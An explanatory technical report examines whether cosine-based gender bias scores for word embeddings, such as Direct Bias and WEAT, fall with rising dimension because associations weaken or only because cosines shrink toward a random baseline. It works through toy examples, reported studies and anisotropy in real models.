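# Does raising embedding dimension reduce implicit bias, or only the bias that cosine similarity measures?

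## Embeddings, cosine similarity and the scores used to measure bias

An embedding represents a word or a longer text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Software learns these numbers from large amounts of writing so that related items get similar vectors. Search engines, recommendation systems and text classifiers then compute with the vectors instead of the words. Because people wrote the training text, the vectors also reflect their social associations. In the embedding of Google News articles that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, the vector for *nurse* is closer to *female* than to *male*.

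Researchers usually score such associations with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, found that one widely used score of this kind falls when embeddings have more dimensions. The added dimensions may weaken the association itself, or they may only lower the cosine while the association stays as strong as before. The answer depends largely on what the scores compute, so the definitions come first.

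### Embeddings and their dimension

Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, and most embedding methods rely on this. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how one popular method, skip-gram, does so. The algorithm starts with a random vector for each word in the vocabulary. It then goes through the text, adjusting the vectors to make each word more similar to its actual neighbours (*apricot* to *jam*) and less similar to a few randomly drawn words (*apricot* to *Tolstoy*). After enough passes, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The algorithm receives no explicit information about gender, but if *nurse* and *she* appear in similar contexts, their vectors converge for the same reason that those of *apricot* and *peach* do.

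An embedding's dimension, d, is the number of values in each vector. Whoever trains the embedding chooses it. Jurafsky and Martin give 50 to 1,000 as the usual range for word vectors, and 300 is a common choice. Embedding models for whole texts are often larger. Google's current model, which Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Gemini Embedding 2*, produces 3,072 values per input and is trained so that the first 768 or the first 1,536 also work alone. Users can choose any size from 128 to 3,072, according to Google's documentation page *Gemini Embedding 2 model*. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large has the same upper limit, according to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates*. Ordinary users can therefore change the dimension, often to save storage, so a link between dimension and bias would matter to them.

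The individual numbers in an embedding have no clear interpretation. No single number represents gender, for example, so anyone measuring it must first find where it lies in the embedding space.

### Cosine similarity

To compare two vectors u and v, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is the dot product, u · v. It is large when both vectors have large values in the same places, but it also favours long vectors, and frequent words tend to have long ones. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing it out:

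$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction) and is 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose that in a two-dimensional embedding *doctor* is (4, 3), *hospital* is (3, 4) and *guitar* is (−3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. The dot product of *doctor* and *hospital* is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For *doctor* and *guitar* the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0. Doubling *doctor* to (8, 6) doubles both its length and its dot product with *hospital*, so their cosine stays at 0.96.

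The denominator of cosine similarity depends on every entry of both vectors, including entries unrelated to the relationship under study. A cosine can therefore fall either because two vectors have less in common or because they have gained components they do not share.

### The gender direction and Direct Bias

The obvious way to find gender in an embedding is to subtract *she* from *he*. Whatever the two words have in common largely cancels, and the remainder should point along the male–female axis. A single pair is noisy, though. *Man*, for instance, is also an exclamation and a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, among them *she–he*, *woman–man*, *daughter–son* and *Mary–John*, and computed the first principal component of their differences. This is the unit vector g along which the differences are largest overall:

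$$g=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \sum_i \big(v\cdot(x_i-y_i)\big)^2$$

where x_i and y_i are the two words of the i-th pair. The vector g is the gender direction. Which end counts as male is arbitrary.

Direct Bias is the average absolute cosine between g and a set N of words that ought to be neutral, such as occupations:

$$\mathrm{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\cos(w,g)\right|^{c}$$

The exponent c sets how strict the score is. When c = 0, every word with any gender component counts in full, and when c = 1, the usual choice, each word counts in proportion to its cosine.

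In an invented example, *he* is (0.8, 0.6) and *she* is (−0.8, 0.6). Their difference is (1.6, 0), so the gender direction g, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0). The occupation words are *carpenter* (0.6, 0.8), *engineer* (0.28, 0.96), *librarian* (−0.28, 0.96) and *nurse* (−0.6, 0.8). These vectors all have length 1, so each word's cosine with g is its first entry. Direct Bias is (0.6 + 0.28 + 0.28 + 0.6)/4 = 0.44. Without the absolute values, the male and female words would cancel and the score would be zero. Real scores are much lower. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported 0.08 for 327 occupation names in the 300-dimensional Google News embedding, and interpreted this as a substantial gender component.

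Direct Bias is only as reliable as the bias direction it uses. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, proved that it can be zero for a word that is clearly closer to one group. A version of their construction uses two pairs whose differences are (2, 4) and (2, −4). In both pairs, the groups differ by 2 in the first entry. The differences in the second entry have opposite signs but are larger, so the principal component is (0, 1). A word at (1, 0), which leans as far as possible towards one group, then scores 0, while a word at (0, 1), which is equally similar to both groups, scores the maximum of 1.

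### The WEAT association and effect size

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, dispenses with a gender direction. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. It compares a word w directly with two sets of attribute words, say male words A and female words B:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

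A positive value means that w is more similar to A, a negative one that it is more similar to B. With A = {*he*} and B = {*she*}, the invented words give these figures:

| Word | Cosine with g | Cosine with *he* | Cosine with *she* | s(w,A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| engineer | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| librarian | −0.28 | 0.35 | 0.80 | −0.45 |
| nurse | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

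Schröder and colleagues showed that s(w,A,B) always equals the cosine between w and the difference of the two attribute averages, multiplied by the length of that difference, where the averages are taken after scaling every attribute vector to length 1. That length is 1.6 here, so the last column is 1.6 times the first column of cosines. The WEAT association is therefore closely related to the projection onto a gender direction. It can fall because w becomes less aligned with that direction or because the male and female words move closer together.

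The effect size takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and sets the gap between their average associations against the overall spread:

$$d_{\mathrm{WEAT}}=\frac{m_X-m_Y}{\sigma_s}$$

Here m_X and m_Y are the average associations of the words in X and in Y, and σ_s is the standard deviation of the associations across both sets together. (The subscript in d_WEAT distinguishes it from the dimension d.) If X = {*carpenter*, *engineer*} and Y = {*librarian*, *nurse*}, the averages are 0.70 and −0.70, the standard deviation of the four associations is 0.75, and the effect size is 1.88. When the two sets are the same size, the effect size always lies between −2 and 2. Unlike Direct Bias, it does not depend on the overall scale of the associations, because a factor common to all of them cancels between numerator and denominator.

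The effect size can be large even when the associations are tiny. If *carpenter* and *engineer* both had an association of 0.01, and *librarian* and *nurse* both had −0.01, the effect size would be exactly 2, its maximum. A high value shows that the gap between the two sets is large relative to the spread of the associations. The effect size also depends on how the words are grouped. If the same four words were regrouped as {*carpenter*, *nurse*} and {*engineer*, *librarian*}, it would be 0, although each word's association would be unchanged.

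### What "implicit bias" means here

The phrase "implicit bias" comes from psychology. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories, and psychologists treat faster sorting as a sign that people associate the paired concepts. The test can detect associations that people do not report and may not know they have. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues modelled WEAT on it, using cosine similarity in place of reaction time. They cautioned that numbers from the two tests are not comparable, because the "subjects" of WEAT are words, not people.

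In embeddings, implicit bias means group associations that the vectors pick up from training text, though no one stated them as a rule. Simple counts may not show these associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that *male nurse* is several times more frequent in text than *female nurse*, presumably because writers leave the expected gender unstated, yet the embedding puts *nurse* on the female side. Not every association is a fault. *Aunt* is female by definition, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "bias" for any prior information and "prejudice" for the harmful kind. The dispute over dimension concerns words like *nurse* and *engineer*, which have no gender by definition.

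Machine-learning theorists use "implicit bias" in an unrelated sense. A large neural network can usually fit its training data in many different ways, and the term refers to the training procedure's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys this tendency. In the simplest case, a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) applies the term to Adam, a popular training algorithm. This literature is not about social groups, and the optimisation sense is not used further here.

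### Two readings of a falling score

Mirzaev and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that a higher-dimensional space might be one that "truly reduces implicit biases", or might only reduce their apparent magnitude because of how cosine similarity behaves in high dimensions. They leaned towards the second explanation.

If adding dimensions really reduces bias, *nurse* should differ less in how it relates to men and women in a larger embedding than in a smaller one, and other ways of examining the vectors should also show the change. If the decline is an artefact of cosine similarity, the association is intact and only the cosines have shrunk, so a measure that does not depend on their size should show little or no change. The two explanations cannot both account for the whole decline, but each could account for part of it.

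Direct Bias alone cannot show whether an embedding has become less biased, as the six invented words illustrate. If each word gets a third entry of 1, *carpenter* becomes (0.6, 0.8, 1), *he* becomes (0.8, 0.6, 1), and so on. The difference between *he* and *she* is unchanged, and so is every occupation's position along it. But each occupation vector is now √2 times as long, so Direct Bias drops from 0.44 to 0.31. Direct Bias also drops to 0.31 if the vectors stay in two dimensions and the occupations move towards neutral, with *carpenter* at (0.42, 0.91), *engineer* at (0.20, 0.98), and *nurse* and *librarian* as their mirror images. Both changes give the same score, but only the second moves the occupations along the gender direction.

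### Score, information and effect

"Less bias" can mean a lower score, less information about gender in the vectors, or a smaller effect on the decisions that people or programs make with those vectors, and any one of these can occur without the others.

The score is the number that a formula such as Direct Bias returns. The information is what someone could recover from the vectors by any method. A common test for it is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict an attribute such as gender from the embedding. In both altered versions of the toy example, a probe would sort the four occupations perfectly, since the male-leaning words still have positive first entries and the female-leaning words negative ones. Real vectors also carry noise, partly from the finite sample of text, which makes a weaker association harder to detect. A probe's accuracy depends on the distance between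 the groups relative to that noise, which a cosine with g does not measure.

Information can also sit where the score does not reach. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each word vector into its component along the gender direction and a residual at right angles to it:

$$w=(w\cdot g)\,g+w_{\perp}$$

Direct Bias depends only on the length of the residual, but the residuals of words that share a stereotype may cluster together. In the Google News embedding, *receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football*, probably because the first two have female associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that deleting every explicitly gendered word from the vocabulary would not remove this pattern.

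The effect on decisions depends on the system that uses the embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that ranks the web pages of computer science students, two of which are identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. If the embedding places *John* nearer to computing terms, John's page comes first. Jurafsky and Martin call this kind of unfairness, where a system distributes jobs or credit unequally, allocational harm, and distinguish it from representational harm, where a system demeans or ignores a group. Halving every cosine would halve the gap between the two pages' scores, but John's page would still come first because the ranking depends only on the order of the scores. If the search engine added the cosine to other evidence, such as how often people click on each page, the smaller gap could be too small to affect the ranking, even if the vectors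 contained as much information about gender as before.

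## Retraining on one corpus: the projection score falls as dimension rises

Bolukbasi and colleagues took a Direct Bias of 0.08 as evidence that the Google News embedding is biased. Mirzaev and colleagues doubted that such a score describes the text. If embeddings trained differently on the same corpus get quite different scores, the scores partly reflect the training choices. They therefore trained embeddings of several dimensions on one corpus and compared their scores.

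### The embeddings

Mirzaev and colleagues trained embeddings on a sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 50,000 terms, using skip-gram and GloVe, which fits the vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. For comparison, they also scored public GloVe embeddings trained on Twitter posts, on Wikipedia combined with the Gigaword news archive, and on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The dimensions in their plots range from 25 to 512.

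Stanford NLP distributes the public Twitter vectors at 25, 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, the Wikipedia and Gigaword vectors at 50, 100, 200 and 300, and the Common Crawl vectors at 300 only. Twitter and Wikipedia–Gigaword therefore overlap at three sizes, and Common Crawl cannot be used to study the effect of dimension. The cleanest evidence comes from the small Wikipedia sample, where the text stays the same throughout. However, Mirzaev and colleagues do not report how many neighbouring words counted as context, how many passes the training made over the text, or whether they repeated any run.

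### Profession scores shrink while their order settles

Mirzaev and colleagues scored a list of professions against the gender direction at each embedding size. At 256 dimensions the scores follow a familiar pattern, with *commander* on the male side and *nurse* on the female side. In larger embeddings the scores cluster more tightly around zero, so Direct Bias falls. They write that it "decays exponentially", but they report no fitted curve and may have meant the word loosely. Under exponential decay, a score that halves between 50 and 100 dimensions would fall to an eighth of its 50-dimension value by 200. The geometric explanation predicts a slower fall, in proportion to 1/√d, which would leave half of that value at 200 dimensions.

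They also checked whether embeddings of different sizes rank the professions in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Four professions make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking gives a tau of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 with the original. Small embeddings produced unstable rankings, but from 128 dimensions upwards the rankings agreed much better.

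A stable order fits the view that cosine similarity alone causes the decline, because shrinking every score by the same factor lowers Direct Bias and leaves tau at 1. But a real weakening of bias that affected all professions equally would also preserve the order. The stable order does count against the possibility that large embeddings lose the information behind the scores altogether, since random noise from training would change the order from one embedding to the next. Some of the surviving information may still be accidental. All the embeddings are trained on the same 23,000 articles, so if *plumber* happens to appear in a few articles about women, every embedding can pick that up.

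The order of professions by score stays fairly similar even when the text and the algorithm change. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81 between profession scores in the Google News embedding and in a GloVe embedding of web pages.

Larger embeddings also tend to give more consistent results on tasks unrelated to bias. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings at six sizes from 25 to 800 dimensions on two copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart. They trained matching classifiers on each pair, some to judge whether a sentence is positive and others to recognise names. As the dimension rose, the paired classifiers generally disagreed less often, although the improvement levelled off. The steadier order of professions may be another case of this pattern. If so, it would favour neither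 explanation of the falling score.

### Dimension moves the score more than the corpus does

Across the embeddings that Mirzaev and colleagues scored, dimension affected Direct Bias more than the choice of corpus did. This result depends on their sample, which covered few corpora but a roughly twentyfold range of dimensions. It is still a serious problem for anyone using published scores to call one corpus more biased than another. Whether Twitter scores higher or lower than Wikipedia even depends on the dimension.

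The simplest version of the cosine explanation does not easily account for this reversal. If Direct Bias shrank by a factor that depended only on dimension, the scores for all corpora would shrink by the same proportion and keep their order. Something about the corpora or their embeddings must also affect the score. Associations might develop differently in the two corpora as dimensions are added, or the vectors might be spread more unevenly in one of them. The reversal might also come from the particular words in the test.

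Mirzaev and colleagues tested the effect of word choice separately, using embeddings of Reddit forums. They repeatedly drew new lists of gendered pairs and neutral words at random from the original lists (bootstrapping) and recomputed the score each time. Word choice affected the score less than dimension did, but its effect was large relative to the differences between forums. At 200 dimensions, the politics forum scored higher than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within chance (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored reliably higher than the politics forum (p < 0.001). They report no such test for Twitter and Wikipedia, so the reversal between those two corpora could be within the range that word choice produces.

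Scores for individual words are even more sensitive. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each of ten gendered pairs separately. Only about a quarter leaned toward the same gender with all ten pairs. With the pair *she–he*, a cosine score put *surgeon* on the male side and *surgeons* on the female side. Direct Bias combines the pairs into one direction, which should smooth out some of this variation.

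Schröder and colleagues nevertheless class Direct Bias as comparable between models, because its possible scores range from 0 to 1 whichever gendered words are used. They describe such fixed limits as a necessary condition for comparability. The results on dimension show why the condition is not sufficient, since a typical word can score much higher on one scale than on another with the same limits.

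Newer models that embed whole texts have a similar problem. Tacheny examined six of them in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026). Their cosines usually rank sentence pairs as people do, but each model's scores fall within a different narrow range, so most pairs can pass a given threshold with one model and few with another. Tacheny's remedy is to convert each model's cosines to a scale of human similarity ratings. For bias scores, Mirzaev and colleagues recommend that researchers make comparisons only with explicit attention to the training settings, and publish those settings along with the variation across word lists.

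### Random word pairs fall too

Mirzaev and colleagues offer one piece of evidence about why the score falls. They averaged the absolute cosines of 1,000 random pairs of words that occur in all the corpora. This average also falls as dimension rises, on an axis marked from 0.07 to 0.30. Most random pairs have little to do with gender, so weaker gender associations are unlikely to explain the fall in their average. They inferred that the fall in Direct Bias is "merely an effect of the properties of the cosine similarity metric", and introduced this with "we believe". That caution is warranted because the random pairs make the explanation plausible but don't test it. As a follow-up, they suggested projecting large embeddings into fewer dimensions to see whether the score recovers.

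The two curves slope the same way, but the argument also depends on how steeply each one falls. Suppose Direct Bias halves from 0.20 to 0.10 between 50 and 200 dimensions, and random pairs start at 0.16. The score then starts at 1.25 times the random average. These invented figures illustrate three possible outcomes:

| Random pairs at 200 dimensions | Direct Bias divided by random pairs | What it would suggest |
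|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | stays at 1.25 | Cosines in general have shrunk, and gender stands out as much as before |
| 0.12 | falls to 0.83 | Gender stands out less, so part of the decline may be real |
| 0.04 | rises to 2.50 | Gender stands out more, although the score has halved |

Mirzaev and colleagues plotted both quantities but did not report their ratio.

Even the ratio would be only a rough guide, because random word pairs are an imperfect baseline. Words can have similar vectors for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as frequency. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia, which preserves how often each word occurs but destroys its contexts. Frequent words still had high cosines with one another in embeddings trained on the shuffled text, where all pairs should be equally similar on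 average. This happened with skip-gram, GloVe and a third method, FastText. Words that occur in every one of Mirzaev and colleagues' corpora are probably fairly common, so frequency may inflate the average cosine for their random pairs. The gender direction is built from differences between word vectors, which largely cancel such shared components, so its cosines may change with dimension at a different rate from those of random pairs.

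A better baseline would be the Direct Bias of words with no gender association, measured at the same dimension. It would be above zero, because chance alignments in opposite directions do not cancel in Direct Bias. To give some idea of how large such alignments are, Zhang and colleagues scored about 48,000 common words in the 300-dimensional Google News embedding, again with ten separate gendered pairs. The signed scores averaged −0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.053, so individual words typically scored well away from zero. These scores are on a slightly different scale from Direct Bias, so one cannot simply subtract 0.053 from Bolukbasi and colleagues' 0.08. The same calculation at 50 and 500 dimensions would show how fast the baseline itself falls.

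Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) make a broader case for such controls in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*. When they simulated data without any bias, WEAT and a related score gave results similar to those that researchers had taken as evidence of bias. They recommend comparing suspect words with neutral ones and reporting the uncertainty.

Shuffled text could provide another control, since it contains no associations to learn. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that skip-gram and GloVe embeddings trained on shuffled Wikipedia still score as biased on a cosine-based gender metric, and that the average male bias grows with a word's frequency. If Mirzaev and colleagues had also trained on a shuffled version of their articles at every dimension, they could have measured how much Direct Bias falls as dimension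 rises when the text contains no associations.

They also measured bias only with cosines. They did not train a classifier to recover gender from the vectors or test a system that uses the vectors to make decisions.

### How repeatable bias scores are

Even without repeat runs, a steady decline across many dimensions is unlikely to be due to chance differences in training, at least for common words. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) used skip-gram and GloVe on three corpora: two Reddit forums, r/AskScience and r/AskHistorians, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each combination of method and corpus, they trained 32 embeddings of 300 dimensions that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They calculated test-retest reliability, which is close to 1 when a word's bias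 scores barely change from run to run. For most words it was above 0.6, which they consider acceptable, though rare words were more likely to have low reliability.

Du and colleagues also found that 23 gendered pairs, taken together, gave acceptably consistent results. This is compatible with the reversals Zhang and colleagues observed, because a large set of pairs can be consistent as a group even if a word with a score near zero leans male with some pairs and female with others.

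Different scoring rules agreed much less well. Du and colleagues compared three:

- the WEAT association, computed with a single gendered pair
- RIPA (Relational Inner Product Association), which projects the word onto the difference between the two gendered words without dividing by the word's length
- a neighbourhood score, which counts how many of the word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male and how many lean female

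For most words, the three rules gave different results for how the bias varies from one gendered pair to another, although the scores had correlations between 0.84 and 0.92. The embedding algorithm accounted for about 43% of the variation in how closely the rules' results matched for a word, and the training corpus accounted for less than 3%.

The choice of rule could matter a good deal when comparing embeddings of different dimensions. In the earlier invented example, adding a third entry lowered Direct Bias, but it would not change RIPA, which does not divide by the word's length. Retraining can also change vector lengths, so RIPA is not automatically comparable across dimensions either.

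Du and colleagues repeated their reliability tests on r/AskHistorians with 100-dimensional skip-gram embeddings, but did not track how the three scores themselves change with dimension. The reliability values changed, but the overall trends stayed the same. Such a check can show that a score is about as repeatable at 100 dimensions as at 300. The score could still be much lower at 300, whether or not the association behind it is weaker.

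## What geometry predicts for unrelated vectors

Mirzaev and colleagues found that the cosines between random word pairs fell along with Direct Bias as dimensions were added, and the researchers attributed both declines to cosine similarity itself. Geometry predicts a decline and its rate. Vectors that point in random directions have no associations, so any Direct Bias they show is due to chance. Their score at a given dimension is the random baseline for that dimension. A score for real words is evidence of bias only if it exceeds this baseline.

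### Why random vectors are nearly at right angles

Take a fixed direction g and a random vector w, both of length 1, where w is equally likely to point anywhere. Because both lengths are 1, the cosine is simply the dot product:

$$\cos(w,g)=g_1w_1+g_2w_2+\dots+g_dw_d$$

Each entry of w is as likely to be positive as negative, so the entries average zero, and so does the cosine. To find how far the cosine typically strays from zero, one needs the average of its square. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) derives it from symmetry. The squared entries of w add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. The product of two different entries averages zero, because reversing the sign of one entry gives an equally likely vector with the opposite product. When one squares the cosine and takes the average, only the squared entries are left:

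$$E[\cos^2]=\sum_i g_i^2\,E[w_i^2]=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i g_i^2=\frac{1}{d}$$

The variance is therefore 1/d and the standard deviation is 1/√d, whichever way g points.

*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) derives the same result from vectors whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms with random signs, which largely cancel, so its typical size grows only as √d. Each vector's length is also about √d, so the product of the two lengths grows as d. Quadrupling the number of dimensions therefore typically doubles the dot product and quadruples the product of the lengths, which halves the cosine.

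For large d the cosines follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. *ABID* (2020) gives the exact distribution for every d, in which the probability density of a cosine c is proportional to

$$(1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

In two dimensions the exponent is negative, so cosines near −1 and 1 are the most common. In three dimensions all cosines are equally likely. In higher dimensions the distribution peaks at zero, and the peak narrows quickly as the dimension grows. A cosine of 0.3 is about a third as likely as a cosine of 0 at 25 dimensions, and about a million times less likely at 300. Roughly two thirds of random vectors are within 11.5 degrees of perpendicular to g at 25 dimensions, and within 3.3 degrees at 300. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) describes the same concentration around 90 degrees for the angles among a large set of random vectors.

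### The random baseline for Direct Bias

Direct Bias averages absolute cosines. The mean absolute value of a normal distribution centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the baseline is

$$E\left|\cos(w,g)\right|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

| Dimension | Standard deviation of the cosine | Random baseline (mean absolute cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
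| 50 | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.046 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

The Direct Bias of 0.08 for occupation words in the 300-dimensional Google News embedding is about 1.7 times the baseline for that dimension. Chance alone would rarely produce a value that high. If the 327 occupations were independent random vectors, their average absolute cosine would fall between 0.042 and 0.050 about 95% of the time, though the true range is somewhat wider because occupation words resemble one another. In a 100-dimensional embedding, however, 0.08 would match the baseline, and in a 50-dimensional one it would be well below the baseline. Whether 0.08 is evidence of bias therefore depends on the dimension.

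Scores for individual words need a stricter standard, because people tend to quote the most extreme ones. Among 327 unrelated vectors, the largest absolute cosine with g would typically be about 0.17 at 300 dimensions and about 0.4 at 50. A list of the "most gendered" occupations from a low-dimensional embedding could therefore look striking even if every score in it were noise.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used such a baseline in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, a study of search models that favour AI-written passages over human-written ones. They examined whether the direction that separates the two kinds of text is similar across datasets. At 768 dimensions, more than 99.7% of random cosines lie within three standard deviations of zero, about ±0.108, so they took cosines outside that range as a sign of unusually strong alignment.

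The baseline follows a power law, so each doubling of the dimension lowers it by 29%. The exponential decline that Mirzaev and colleagues describe would be far steeper in large embeddings. An exponential curve through the baseline's values at 25 and 50 dimensions would drop to 0.0035 by 300, less than a tenth of the actual 0.046. If Direct Bias did fall exponentially, something other than concentration would have to explain the decline. Plotting the scores with logarithmic scales on both axes would distinguish the two, because a power law gives a straight line and an exponential curve bends downwards.

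### Adding an association that does not change

Real occupation words are presumably not random with respect to gender. Suppose that each word has a fixed association s with the gender direction and that the rest of its vector is random. Its cosine is then s plus a random part that averages zero and has a variance of about 1/d. In the average square the cross term between the two disappears, which leaves

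$$E[\cos^2]\approx s^2+\frac{1}{d}$$

*Node Similarities under Random Projections* (2024) proves a closely related result for vectors randomly projected into fewer dimensions. If the original cosine is ρ, the cosine after projection into d dimensions is approximately normal around ρ, with variance (1 − ρ²)²/d. When ρ is 0.05, that variance is within 1% of 1/d. In the paper's simulation, with an original cosine of 0.154 and 100 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.098, so roughly one projection in 17 would reverse the cosine's sign.

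With s = 0.05 for every word, the scores are as follows:

| Dimension | Root mean square cosine | Direct Bias | Random baseline | Direct Bias divided by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.165 | 0.160 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.046 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.025 | 2.0 |

Direct Bias falls by more than two thirds between 25 and 1,000 dimensions, although the association never changes. Nearly all of the score is noise at 25 dimensions, but by 1,000 most of it comes from the association, and the score has almost stopped falling. The ratio of the score to the baseline doubles over the same range because the noise shrinks while the association stays the same. A constant ratio would therefore mean that the cosine due to the association had shrunk as fast as the noise.

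The same formula gives a better estimate of how much of the Google News score is noise. The mean squares of the noise and the associations add, but their average absolute values don't, so subtracting 0.046 from 0.08 would be wrong. If the occupation scores follow a normal distribution, an average absolute value of 0.08 corresponds to a mean square of about 0.0100. Noise contributes 1/300, or 0.0033, a third of the total. The remaining 0.0067 corresponds to a root mean square association of 0.082. With the same associations, a 50-dimensional embedding would have a Direct Bias of about 0.13.

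If the scores are pure noise, they fall towards zero in proportion to 1/√d, but with a lasting association they level off above zero. The difference is easiest to see with squared cosines, which Direct Bias gives when its exponent c is 2. Their mean, plotted against 1/d, should form a straight line that meets the vertical axis at the average of s², which is zero if the scores are pure noise. The embeddings that Mirzaev and colleagues trained were probably large enough to show the difference, since at 512 dimensions an association of 0.05 would raise the mean squared cosine from 0.0020 to 0.0045. They write that the bias measure approaches zero as dimension rises, but they did not test whether it would level off before reaching zero.

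A floor would be good evidence of a lasting association, but its absence would be little evidence against one, because the calculation holds s fixed as a cosine. If a word keeps the same position along the gender direction while new dimensions make its vector longer, as in the invented example with a third entry, the cosine due to gender also shrinks. When every added dimension contributes equally to the length, this cosine shrinks as 1/√d, the same rate as noise, so there is no floor.

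If the professions' scores were only noise, independent from one embedding to the next, two separately trained embeddings would rank the professions no more alike than chance at any dimension. If the words have lasting associations of different sizes, agreement should improve as the noise shrinks with rising dimension. If those associations have a standard deviation of 0.05 across words, the expected correlation between the scores from two embeddings is 0.06 at 25 dimensions and 0.56 at 512. The 2019 rankings were stable only at 128 dimensions and above, which resembles this pattern, though chance features of the shared training text may explain part of the agreement.

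### How well real embeddings fit the theory

The theory assumes that vectors spread evenly in all directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked its predictions on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors after whitening them. Whitening shifts the vectors so that their average is zero, then rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. For 10,000 random pairs of words, the inverse of the variance of the cosines was 309.7, close to the predicted 300, and the histogram of the cosines matched the normal curve.

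The match is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the variance of the dot product between random pairs of whitened vectors always equals the number of dimensions. Only differences in length could have prevented the match. The result confirms that word vectors behave like random ones once whitening has removed their uneven spread, but it does not show that the baseline applies to the raw vectors people usually score.

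Raw vectors are often spread very unevenly across directions, a property known as anisotropy. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured the cosines among 2,000 randomly sampled vectors from each of seven models. Some of these models, such as BERT and GPT-2, compute a word's vector from the sentence around it. SimCSE-BERT is BERT with extra training that tends to spread sentence vectors apart.

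| Model | Dimension | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Standard deviation after whitening | Predicted, 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100 | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Google News | 300 | 0.059 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 768 | 0.386 | 0.094 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| BERT | 768 | 0.821 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.036 |

For random vectors the mean would be zero in every row. In GPT-2 almost any two vectors point in nearly the same direction, despite its 768 dimensions. After whitening, the means in all five rows fall to 0.040 or less, and the standard deviations come close to the prediction, though they remain slightly larger. (What whitening does to bias scores is a separate matter.)

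A high mean cosine shows that the vectors share a large common component. This component largely cancels out of the gender direction, but it makes every word vector longer and so lowers Direct Bias. A mean cosine of 0.997 implies that the common component accounts for about 99.7% of a typical vector's squared length, which leaves only 0.3% for everything that distinguishes one word from another. If the gender direction is at right angles to the common component, a typical word's cosine with the gender direction cannot exceed about √0.003, or 0.055. GPT-2 would then get a very low Direct Bias whatever its gender associations were.

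### The number of directions that vectors actually use

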